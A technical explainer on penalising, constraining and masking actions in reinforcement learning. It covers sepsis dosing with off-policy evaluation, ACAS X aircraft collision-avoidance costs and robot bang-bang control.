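# Penalising and limiting actions in reinforcement learning for safety-critical control

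## What it means to penalise or limit an agent's actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions that collect as much reward as possible. A well-trained agent will choose a larger dose, a further alert or another motor adjustment if it raises the expected reward even slightly. In intensive care, aviation, robotics and power grids, designers often want fewer or smaller interventions, so they penalise actions or remove most of them from the agent's options.

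A controller that sets a drug dose shows the basic terms. Suppose the drug is a vasopressor, which raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, and the patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours the controller reads the patient's condition (blood pressure, laboratory results, earlier doses), which is the state $s$, and picks a dose, which is the action $a$. The policy $\pi$ is the rule, usually learned, that maps the state to an action or to probabilities over actions, so that $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of dose $a$ in state $s$. After each decision the controller receives a number, the reward $r$. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, here the patient's stay, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

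$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ when $\pi$ makes every decision. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return when the controller gives dose $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Many algorithms estimate $Q$ and then shift the policy towards the doses where $Q$ is high.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses the records of 19,275 intensive care patients to define a treatment problem. Vasopressor and intravenous fluid each have five dose levels, including zero, which gives 25 possible actions at every step. The reward is zero until the end of the stay, then +100 for survival or −100 for death, so it does not penalise treatment itself.

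### Learning and judging a policy from records

Hospitals would not let an untrained agent experiment on patients, so medical studies mostly train agents offline, on a fixed set of past cases in which clinicians chose the doses. The learned policy is hard to evaluate because researchers cannot run it to see what happens. They instead use off-policy evaluation, which uses data produced by one policy to estimate how well another would perform.

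Weighted importance sampling is the version that recurs in the medical literature. It keeps the recorded outcomes but counts some patients more than others, according to how likely their treatment would have been under the new policy. Write $\pi_b$ for the clinicians' policy. Patient $j$, with $L$ decisions and return $G_j$, gets the weight $w_j$, and the estimate is a weighted average:

$$w_j = \prod_{t=1}^{L} \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}, \qquad \hat v(\pi) = \frac{\sum_j w_j G_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

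Suppose a learned policy always gives one dose in each state, and a patient received exactly those doses at two decisions. If clinicians choose the first dose half the time and the second a quarter of the time, the patient's weight is 1/0.5 × 1/0.25 = 8. If the clinicians had departed from the learned policy even once, the weight would be zero and the patient would drop out of the estimate. Tang and Wiens (2021) explain in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that dividing by the sum of the weights makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias, which vanishes as the data grow. Researchers also have to estimate the clinicians' probabilities, which are unknown, by counting or by fitting a model that predicts the dose from the state.

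The longer a patient's stay, the less likely it is that the clinicians' decisions match the learned policy throughout. If clinicians agree with the policy at 80% of decisions, independently each time, they agree at all of 13 decisions for about one patient in 18. At 60% agreement, it is about one in 770. In the sepsis data of Gottesman and colleagues, where the average stay was 13 intervals, only 25 of 3,855 test patients had non-zero weight under the learned policy, and those 25 stayed 3.7 intervals on average. A policy that always copied the clinicians' most common choice gave non-zero weight to only 167. One weighted estimator ranked a policy of never treating anybody above all the others, because the patients who matched it had needed no treatment and mostly survived. This bias favours agents that do little, so anyone who wants to show that such an agent does well has to account for it.

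Tang and Wiens describe a partial remedy, which is to soften the policy, for instance by giving its chosen dose a probability of 0.99 and spreading the remaining 0.01 over the other doses. A single disagreement then shrinks a patient's weight without reducing it to zero. Per-decision weighting, another partial remedy, multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that moment, so it does little when the only reward comes at the end. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) still sets out both forms of weighting for intensive care policies.

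The usual check is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_j)^2 / \sum w_j^2$, which equals the number of patients when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 when a single patient dominates. Gottesman and colleagues use the simpler count of patients with non-zero weight. The figures have not improved with newer models. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, report an effective sample size of 1.9 out of 500 patients for their own policy, with one patient carrying two thirds of the total weight. The effective sample can also be small when episodes are short. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied stroke treatment with two decisions per patient and got an effective sample size of 0.21% of 44,894 patients, or about 94.

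Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate estimate of $Q$ for the policy under test and needs no weights. The estimated gain over physicians was small (+0.0069, p = 0.048), and it shrank to +0.0033 (p = 0.132) once Rhee removed the part of the reward that the patient's condition at admission predicted. Even without weights, an evaluation can credit the treatment for outcomes that reflect how sick the patients were.

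### Five meanings of "conservative"

Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to stay with policies similar to the physicians' own, since the records hold little evidence about anything else. That is one sense in which people call a policy conservative. At least five are in use:

- Small actions: the dose is low. A magnitude penalty, a cost that grows with the size of the action, pushes this way.
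- Unchanged actions: the dose stays near the one before it, whatever its level. The matching cost is a change penalty, which grows with the difference between the two.
- Rare actions: the controller mostly takes the default action, the one that counts as not intervening. Depending on the problem this means giving nothing or leaving the current setting alone. An intervention cost, a fixed charge for acting at all, encourages it.
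- Few distinct actions: the controller uses a handful of doses out of the many it could give.
- Actions close to a reference policy, such as clinicians' practice or a trusted controller.

Penalising large actions can conflict with penalising changes in action or departures from usual practice. If the blood pressure of a patient on a high vasopressor dose has just recovered, a controller that favours small actions cuts the dose to near zero at once, while one that favours unchanged actions keeps it high. Both are conservative by their own measure, but the first makes the largest change available. Gottesman and colleagues encountered a real conflict of this kind. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which was about as far from clinical practice as a policy could get, because clinicians treat such patients aggressively. The training data included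 many of these patients who died under heavy treatment and almost no records of similar patients without it.

The word "conservative" also appears in the name of conservative Q-learning, an algorithm designed to keep its value estimates low for actions that are missing from the data. This makes it less likely to overrate an untried dose, and so tends to keep the policy near the reference. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, warn that the algorithm can be too conservative and may keep recommending the common treatment where clinicians rarely gave the better one.

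"Sparse" also has two meanings. Behaviour is sparse in time when the agent takes the default action at most time steps. A policy is sparse in choice when its support, the set of actions with non-zero probability in a given state, is small. Neither implies the other. If the default is to give no dose, a controller that gives everyone two units every four hours is sparse in choice, because its support is a single dose, but it never takes the default. A controller that gives nothing with probability 0.95 and spreads the other 0.05 over all 24 possible doses is sparse in time, but its support includes every action at every step.

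*A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yang and Zhang, 2019) measures a policy's sparsity as the share of all state-action pairs that have non-zero probability. With 25 doses, a policy that gives non-zero probability to only one dose in each state scores 1/25. It may still use all 25 doses across different states, so using few doses in each state does not by itself mean using few doses overall. Most neural-network policies score 1, because the softmax function that turns their outputs into probabilities never returns an exact zero. The section on ruling out most doses describes functions that do.

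### Four places to put the preference

A designer who has decided what to discourage can express this through the reward, the loss that trains the policy, a constraint, or the list of allowed actions.

When the penalty is part of the reward, the agent receives $r - \lambda c(a)$, where $c(a)$ is the penalty for action $a$ and $\lambda$ is its weight. $Q$ then includes the penalties for all later actions as well as the current one. Suppose each dose has a penalty of 1 and an early dose makes three later ones unnecessary. The early dose adds a penalty of 1 now but avoids 3 later, so the agent gives it, even if the patient's outcome would be the same either way.

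A term in the training loss has no such foresight. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set the two side by side for a penalty $D$ on distance from the reference policy. In both versions the policy update maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \alpha D\left(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi_b(\cdot|s)\right)$$

In the value version, $Q$ also includes the penalties of all future states. In the other version, $Q$ includes only task reward and $D$ affects only the policy update, so the early dose gets no credit for the three penalties it would prevent. Smoothness losses for robots, which a later section covers, also work this way. The same split exists in language model training, where *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives one form of the penalty that penalises each piece of text for all the divergence that follows it, and another that penalises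 it only for its own.

The drawback of foresight is that a term in the reward can change the task. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, demonstrate this with a bonus for random behaviour, a common aid to exploration. Their agent walked along a chain of five positions and lost 0.05 per step until it reached the end. With a bonus of about 0.14 per step, it gained 0.09 per step instead and hardly ever finished. When they moved the same term into the policy loss, the agent learned the task. A penalty on actions has the opposite sign, so it lowers the total reward for long episodes and encourages the agent to end them early. In a hospital, an episode can end in death, so the reward for survival has to outweigh any penalties the agent would avoid by treating the patient less.

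A constraint states a level where a penalty states a price. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the standard form: maximise the expected return among policies whose expected total cost stays at or below a limit $d$. The usual way to solve it is through the Lagrangian,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] - d\right)$$

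The algorithm trains on $r - \lambda c$ as before, but raises $\lambda$ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it while the policy is below the limit. With unlimited data, this reaches the best policy within the limit, according to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026). However, the limit applies to an average, so a limit of two dose changes per patient allows none for one patient and four for the next.

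Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that non-negotiable requirements should be written as constraints. A penalty coefficient has no meaning by itself, so finding one that yields the desired level takes repeated training. In their example of a neural network that should keep half its connections, it took seven runs. Outsiders can also check whether a stated limit has been violated, whereas lowering a coefficient looks like ordinary tuning. They accept penalties for soft preferences, and many preferences in medicine and robotics are soft. A method may also fail to enforce its stated limit. Wu and colleagues found that an earlier method with an adjustable weight almost never met its own threshold, so the weight kept rising, and a well-chosen fixed weight did slightly better.

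The bluntest way to limit an agent is to remove actions from its choices. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, describe how to do this with a mask. A network scores each action, and the program replaces the scores of forbidden actions with a huge negative number before converting scores to probabilities. If four actions each have a probability of 0.25, masking one lowers its probability to practically zero and raises the others to 0.33. Training then no longer adjusts the masked action's score. In principle a penalty can have the same effect, since *VAM* (2026) notes that an infinite penalty amounts to a mask.

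Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties by training agents to gather resources in a simple strategy game where most commands are invalid. With a mask that blocked invalid commands, the agents scored 40 on every map size. With penalties, they averaged at most 1 on the three larger maps. On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 per invalid command also led to a score of 40, but a penalty of 1 produced an agent that stopped choosing invalid units and gathered nothing. Masks also have a weakness. When the researchers removed the mask after training, the score on the largest map fell to about 17, because the agents had learned very little about the blocked commands.

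Removing invalid commands from a game agent's options loses nothing useful, but a designer who removes a drug dose may remove one that some patient needs. Restricting the options can also make an agent use the remaining ones more. When Gottesman and colleagues let an agent decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it did so noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only care it could provide. The overuse disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to the agent's options.

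### One dose, three penalties

The shape of a penalty matters as much as where it is applied, as we can see from a single decision. Suppose the ideal dose is $x > 0$ and the controller chooses $a$ to minimise the squared error $(x-a)^2$ plus a penalty of weight $\lambda$.

With a squared penalty $\lambda a^2$, setting the slope $-2(x-a) + 2\lambda a$ to zero gives $a = x/(1+\lambda)$. With an absolute penalty $\lambda |a|$, each extra unit of drug costs the same $\lambda$, while the benefit of the very first bit is $2x$. If $2x$ is no more than $\lambda$, the best dose is zero; otherwise it is $x - \lambda/2$. A fixed cost $\lambda$ for any non-zero dose leaves only two candidates, because a controller that has paid the charge may as well give the full $x$. Giving it costs $\lambda$ and giving nothing costs $x^2$, so the controller acts only if $x^2 > \lambda$. For $\lambda = 1$:

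| Penalty | Best dose | $x = 3$ | $x = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | $x/(1+\lambda)$ | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Absolute | $x-\lambda/2$, or 0 if $x \le \lambda/2$ | 2.5 | 0 |
| Fixed | $x$ if $x^2>\lambda$, otherwise 0 | 3 | 0 |

The squared penalty is the most convenient of the three for gradient-based training, but it makes interventions weaker rather than fewer. The patient who needs 3 units receives 1.5, and the patient who hardly needs the drug still receives some. The fixed penalty removes small doses and leaves large ones unchanged. The absolute penalty also removes small doses, but it reduces every other dose by half a unit.

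The penalty can instead apply to the change $a - a_{\text{prev}}$ from the previous dose. The algebra is the same, with distance from the previous dose replacing distance from zero. Suppose the patient is on 3 units and $\lambda$ is still 1. If the ideal dose drifts to 3.4, the squared penalty moves the dose to 3.2, while the absolute and fixed penalties leave it at exactly 3. If the ideal jumps to 5, the new dose is 4 under the squared penalty, 4.5 under the absolute penalty and 5 under the fixed penalty. The absolute penalty leaves the dose unchanged for any ideal between 2.5 and 3.5, and the fixed penalty does so for any ideal between 2 and 4. The squared penalty has no such range, so even a small fluctuation in the ideal dose changes the patient's dose by half as much.

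The squared penalty can use a reference dose in place of the previous dose, and the result is then a weighted average of the ideal dose and the reference. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, blend a learning agent's action with that of a trusted controller, giving the controller a share $\beta$. They prove that, on average, the blend equals the solution of a penalised problem with weight $\beta/(1-\beta)$, so an equal blend corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, the weight in the table.

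### Why the thresholds move over time

A real treatment involves a sequence of decisions, so the cut-off points above no longer hold. Suppose there is a fixed penalty for changing the dose, with $\lambda = 1$, and the ideal dose moves by $d$. In a single decision, the controller changes the dose if $d^2 > 1$. If the new ideal will last for four steps, one change removes four steps of error, so it is worthwhile if $4d^2 > 1$, or when the shift exceeds half a unit. If the ideal will return to its old level after one step, following it incurs the penalty twice, so the shift must exceed $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4 units. The same $\lambda$ gives three different thresholds, so a designer cannot tell from $\lambda$ alone how large a deviation the agent will tolerate.

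Economists have worked out this problem for investors, whose ideal portfolio drifts while every trade costs money. The penalties still differ in the same way. *Optimal Investment and Consumption Strategies with General Cost Structure under CRRA Utility* (2023) finds that fixed or proportional costs create a range in which the investor does not trade, while a purely quadratic cost leads to continuous adjustment. With a fixed cost alone, the investor trades all the way back to the target, as *A Primer on Portfolio Choice with Small Transaction Costs* (2016) describes. However, the width of the range depends differently on the fixed cost. In a single decision, it grows with the square root of the cost, so cutting the cost to a quarter halves the range. *Balancing small fixed and proportional transaction cost in trading strategies* (2013) derives a fourth root for the continuing problem when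 the cost is small, which means the cost must fall to a sixteenth to halve the range.

Uncertainty is also a reason for a controller to wait. If it waits one more step, it learns whether the shift was real and can still act later. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) studies the option to wait for irreversible investments, where investing as soon as benefits exceed costs is no longer right. Hsu and Chang (1991), in *Hysteresis and Asset Fixity under Uncertainty*, find the same effect in farm investment, where continuing uncertainty about revenue widens the range in which the farmer does best to change nothing.

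## Pricing alerts in aircraft collision avoidance

Collision avoidance on airliners requires this kind of decision continually. Every alert has a downside, and waiting a second or two can show whether the pilots need one.

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a last safeguard in case air traffic control and the pilots' lookout fail. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and, if a collision looks likely, issues an instruction to climb or descend, called an advisory. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes its rules. TCAS first extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft will soon pass too close, it simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilots take five seconds to react, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance. It then issues the mildest advisory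 in that direction that still gives enough separation. Many other rules allow for sensor errors and determine when to strengthen or reverse an advisory. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both do and their pilots obey.

The rules also produce many nuisance alerts. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that over more than four years of US monitoring, about half of all advisories went to aircraft with a routine vertical separation of 500 feet under visual procedures. Another 12% occurred on approaches to parallel runways. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) warns that too many alerts can lead pilots to stop complying and can cause collisions with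 third aircraft. Developers struggled to fix this by editing the rules, because changing one threshold could affect both collision risk and alert rates in ways that were hard to predict.

### Replacing the rules with a table

In the early 2010s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to support a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Its designers specify how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out from this when to alert. ACAS Xa is for airliners and ACAS Xu is for large drones.

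Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos built an early prototype. They treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a cost for each step. Their state has five variables: the altitude difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until the two are horizontally closest, and the current advisory, including the seconds left until the pilot responds. Dividing these variables into a grid gives 8.7 million states. The state has to include the current advisory because a reversal would otherwise be indistinguishable from a first alert and could not be penalised separately.

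The prototype has seven actions. The default, "clear of conflict", leaves the pilots free to fly as they like. The first alert is an instruction to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Later alerts can raise the rate to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the direction, and in the model pilots respond to these after three seconds instead of five. ACAS X also has milder advisories, such as "do not climb". *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) lists 16 advisories plus the default.

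The computer finds the best action for every state by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of closest approach. At that moment a state costs 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically, and 0 otherwise. For one second earlier, the program takes each action's immediate cost, adds the average cost of the states that may follow, and keeps the lowest total:

$$J_k(s) = \min_a \Big[ C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, J_{k-1}(s') \Big]$$

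Here $J_k(s)$ is the lowest expected cost over the next $k$ seconds, $C$ is the immediate cost and $T$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. Repeating the step for earlier and earlier seconds fills the table in under a minute on one processor core. In flight, the system looks up the expected cost of each action once a second and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. If the sensors leave the state uncertain, it averages the costs over the likely states.

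This is planning with a known model, because the designers supply the transition probabilities. A reinforcement learning agent would have to learn the consequences of its actions by trial and error. But the costs play the same role in both. The entries in the table are Q-values with the sign reversed, and a learning agent with the same costs would try to estimate the same numbers. ACAS X therefore shows what behaviour a set of costs produces when the optimisation is close to exact.

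### What the prices imply

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos published the costs of their prototype:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First alert | 0.01 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

These values were chosen "somewhat arbitrarily", and the certified system does not use them. A near mid-air collision usually means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The alert cost is an intervention cost. The last line is a small reward that encourages the system to end an alert once the danger is over.

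As an example with invented risks, suppose the system makes a single decision, and the chance of a near-collision is 3% without an alert and 0.5% with one. The alert lowers the expected collision penalty by 0.025, more than its own penalty of 0.01, so the system alerts. If the risks are 1.2% and 0.4%, the alert lowers the expected penalty by only 0.008, so the system does not alert, although an alert would cut the risk by two thirds. The system alerts only if doing so lowers the risk by more than one percentage point, which means the designers accept up to 100 alerts to prevent one near-collision. Katz and colleagues put the chance that a near-collision is an actual collision below one in ten, so this limit corresponds to more than 1,000 alerts per collision prevented.

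A high risk triggers an alert only if the alert would reduce that risk. The prototype never issues a first alert in the last five seconds, because its simulated pilots need five seconds to respond. Real pilots are sometimes faster, so ACAS X uses a range of response times.

Now suppose that the pilot is already following an advisory to descend when the intruder starts to descend as well. Continuing carries a 2% risk, and reversing to a climb carries 1.2%. The climb is less risky, but reversing adds a penalty of 0.01 and saves only 0.008, so the system keeps the descent. If the risk of continuing rises to 2.5%, reversing saves 0.013 and the system switches to the climb. A stronger descent may have a lower total cost than either option. If it would reduce the original 2% risk to 1%, its total cost is 0.010 + 0.009 = 0.019, slightly less than the 0.020 for continuing.

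The reversal cost also affects the timing of the first alert. When the intruder is at nearly the same altitude, it may end up above or below. Suppose an alert now has an even chance of pointing the wrong way and needing a reversal. Its expected cost is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.015. If the right direction will be clear in two seconds, an alert then has a cost of only 0.01, so waiting is better as long as it adds less than half a percentage point of collision risk. The computed table includes delays like this. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that these delays surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS never waits in this way.

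The expected costs of alerting and not alerting can be close. In one simulated encounter, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos found an expected cost of 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no alert and 0.020 for a climb. The prototype issued a descend advisory and strengthened it eight seconds later, and the aircraft passed 396 feet apart. In the same encounter, TCAS issued a climb advisory and reversed it ten seconds later, and the aircraft passed 94 feet apart.

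### Fewer alerts and fewer near-collisions

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared the prototype with TCAS on a million simulated head-on encounters, about 13% of which would have ended with the aircraft within 100 feet vertically. The prototype had 3 near-collisions and TCAS had 169. The prototype issued about 690,000 alerts, compared with 994,000 for TCAS, and reversed its advisories about 9,600 times, compared with 197,000. It strengthened advisories more than twice as often as TCAS, which is consistent with alerting late and adjusting afterwards. The test favoured the prototype because the simulated aircraft moved exactly as its model assumed.

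The same researchers varied the penalty for an alert from 0 to 1 while keeping the other penalties fixed. Lower alert penalties led to more alerts and fewer near-collisions. The prototype could match or beat the safety of TCAS with far fewer alerts, so a designer can start with a required level of safety and pick the alert penalty that meets it with the fewest alerts. The penalty's value then needs no separate justification, because it is chosen to meet the safety requirement.

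*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces FAA results for a much later version of ACAS Xa. The LLCEM encounters in the table come from a statistical model of US airspace that Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, built from radar records.

| Measure | Encounter set | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | LLCEM (6.0 million encounters) | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
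| Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | SAVAL (75.2 million) | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | SA01 (100,000) | 411 | 187 | 54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | TRAMS (293,101) | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Reversals | TRAMS (293,101) | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

The safety gain in the two largest sets is far smaller than in the head-on test, but it comes with about half as many alerts. It is unclear how much of this is due to the penalties on alerts, because ACAS X also accounts for unlikely manoeuvres and tracks intruders more accurately. Both should reduce near-collisions and false alarms whatever the penalties are.

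The results also depend on what the designers included in the model. An earlier version, which Kochenderfer and colleagues tested in 2012, issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS overall but 38% more during approaches to parallel runways. The model left out these approaches, in which aircraft fly close together on purpose, so the system treated them as dangerous.

### Setting the prices

Developers spent 15 months tuning ACAS X, according to Katz and colleagues. They repeatedly simulated encounters, compared collision risk and alert rates with the targets, and adjusted the logic by hand or with an optimiser. ACAS X also adds penalties that are not in the table when it looks up an action, for instance to discourage descents close to the ground. When two aircraft both have the system, one chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb". The other then adds a very large penalty to every climb,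 which works like the masks described earlier. Because these penalties are added only at lookup, the values in the table do not account for them in advance.

The same kind of penalty also works, less reliably, for a learned policy. Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, trained a neural network for drones that can climb, descend and turn. They penalised near-collisions, alerts and reversals, and added a penalty for ending an alert. Without it, the agent could avoid the reversal penalty by stopping a manoeuvre and starting the opposite one a moment later. The 2011 prototype has little incentive to do this, because a new alert is penalised as much as a reversal and the pilot takes longer to respond to it.

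Cone and colleagues kept the near-collision cost at 1 and searched for better values of the other three:

| | Alert cost | Reversal cost | Cost of ending an alert | Near-collisions | Alerts | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.62% | 16.0% | 1.9% |
| Tuned network | 0.0007 | 0.087 | 0.013 | 0.24% | 21.6% | 0.5% |
| ACAS Xu | – | – | – | 0.10% | 19.5% | 0.3% |

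The rates come from 50,000 simulated encounters, half of which would have led to a near-collision without any action. Tuning cut near-collisions by 61% but increased alerts by a third. ACAS Xu, which uses tables, still performed better on all three measures.

A larger problem was that the same penalties did not always produce the same behaviour. The researchers trained three networks for each set of penalties, with different random starting values. For one set in which alerts carried almost no penalty, the three networks alerted in 19%, 32% and 92% of encounters. For the set they chose, the range was 19% to 27%. In dynamic programming, the penalties and the model determine the table, but a designer using a learned policy has to check what the training run produced. Cone and colleagues suspect that the training encounters made the problem worse, because about 40% of them would have ended in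 a near-collision without action, which may have taught many networks to alert every time.

Well-chosen penalties also cannot make up for ineffective actions. In *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) applied the ACAS X penalty structure to a system that could only tell aircraft to speed up or slow down, which would keep air taxis on their planned routes. But slowing down only delays a head-on collision, and gentle speed changes take a long time to take effect, so the system had to alert early. It alerted three to four times as often as versions that advise aircraft to climb, descend or turn, and its collision risk was 6 to 69 times higher. Restricting an agent to mild actions can therefore lead to more interventions.

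### Checking the finished table

A short list of advisories makes some checks easier, but the policy is still large. Cleaveland and colleagues count more than 29 million regions in the main lookup table, which would give at least half a trillion cases to verify, too many to check directly. They instead prove properties of the advisories. Nearly every advisory can be described by a direction and a target vertical speed, so one set of formulas can cover almost the whole list. For a given advisory, the formulas describe a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will not have a near-collision. Earlier proofs assumed that the intruder flies straight. Cleaveland and colleagues let it manoeuvre against the aircraft, within limits on its acceleration, and prove that the pilot still has a way to avoid it. These proofs cover the table's advice only where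 that advice keeps the aircraft inside a safe region.

Developers can also inspect the policy directly by fixing the two vertical speeds and the current advisory, then plotting the best action against altitude difference and time, with one colour for each advisory. The delays for intruders at the same altitude show up as a notch in the coloured area. Such a plot would be much harder to read with hundreds of possible actions. Each plot shows only one slice of the table, so it can reveal odd behaviour there but cannot rule it out elsewhere.

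Stress testing looks for failures without examining the table. Lee and colleagues trained a second reinforcement learning agent to control the random events in a simulator, such as how pilots fly when they have no advisory, and rewarded it for finding the most probable route to a near-collision. It found a route to a near-collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters that started from dangerous positions. Most of these near-collisions required several unlikely events at once. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so the pilot began to climb from below the intruder.

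The search also found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. Some exposed a design fault. Aircraft coordinate in pairs, and occasionally all three received contradictory messages. As a result, the system gave them all the same vertical rate, so they gained no separation. Neither the size of the action set nor the penalties for alerting caused this fault. The developers already knew of the problem, which TCAS shares, and were working on it.

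Flight tests exposed other problems. According to Katz and colleagues, developers flew 279 scripted encounters with ACAS Xa, then tested it for nine months in ordinary operations across the United States. The nine-month trial led to changes in the early warnings that precede an advisory and in the software that tracks intruders.

RTCA, the body that writes US avionics standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The table had helped because manufacturers no longer had to translate a long list of rules into code and could install an update by loading a new table. Katz and colleagues see the move from explicit rules to an optimised table as a significant step in regulators' acceptance of complex decision systems. They also say that work on the table spurred research on verifying neural networks. Engineers compressed the table into neural networks to save memory, and these became one of the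 first applications for tools that prove properties of a network, for example that it always advises climbing when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below.

In *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone (2016) give the optimiser less direct control over the aircraft. They start from a simple avoidance rule that is trustworthy for a known range of settings, and use dynamic programming only to adjust those settings in flight.

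### Do priced alerts come too late?

Penalising a system for every alert can make it hold back some that pilots need, and Lee and colleagues found cases of this. They ran ACAS Xa and TCAS side by side, searched 2,700 encounters, and found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS Xa, from 10 starting positions. In one, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS alerted both aircraft early enough, but ACAS Xa alerted one of them too late. Lee and colleagues say that alerting late reduces unnecessary alerts but can sometimes be harmful when aircraft climb or descend fast.

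The reverse search found 39 near-collisions that occurred only with TCAS, from 22 starting positions. In several, TCAS ordered a manoeuvre and then reversed it, and pilots responded after the aircraft had already crossed in altitude. ACAS Xa avoided some of these near-collisions by giving its first advisory earlier than TCAS, so it does not always alert later. The larger simulations also show that ACAS Xa is safer than TCAS overall.

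Being safer than TCAS does not fully answer the objection, because lowering the penalty for alerting reduced near-collisions further in the 2011 experiments. Within the model, the penalty therefore sacrifices some safety. It is justified mostly by effects outside the model, since pilots lose trust after too many false alarms and manoeuvres can endanger other traffic. Lee and colleagues' simulated pilots always obey after a fixed delay, however many needless alerts they have had, so the simulations cannot test whether fewer alerts make real pilots more likely to comply.

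## Penalising effort and change in robots and quadrotors

A robot's controller can send each motor any value within a range, many times a second, whereas a collision avoidance system chooses from a short list of advisories. If designers don't penalise the controller's commands, a learned policy often jumps between the largest and smallest values allowed, which engineers call bang-bang control. On a real machine this wastes power, overheats motors and wears out parts, though it does no harm in a simulator.

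### Why agents go to extremes

*Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) explains the behaviour with a result from control theory. It considers a command $a$ between −1 and 1 whose effect on the motion is proportional to its size. Let $b$ be the gain in future reward from each extra unit of command in the current state. The best command then maximises $ba - c(a)$, where $c(a)$ is the magnitude penalty. Without the penalty, this expression is a straight line in $a$, so its maximum is at one end of the range even if $b$ is tiny.

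| Penalty $c(a)$ | Best command | $b = 0.6$ | $b = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 if $b$ is positive, −1 if negative | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute | 0 if $b$ is between −1 and 1, otherwise 1 or −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Squared | $b/2$, cut off at −1 and 1 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

The absolute penalty leaves the motor either off or at full strength. In the earlier dosing example it also shrank the large doses, because the benefit of extra drug levelled off near the ideal dose. Here the benefit does not level off, and of these three options only the squared penalty produces intermediate commands.

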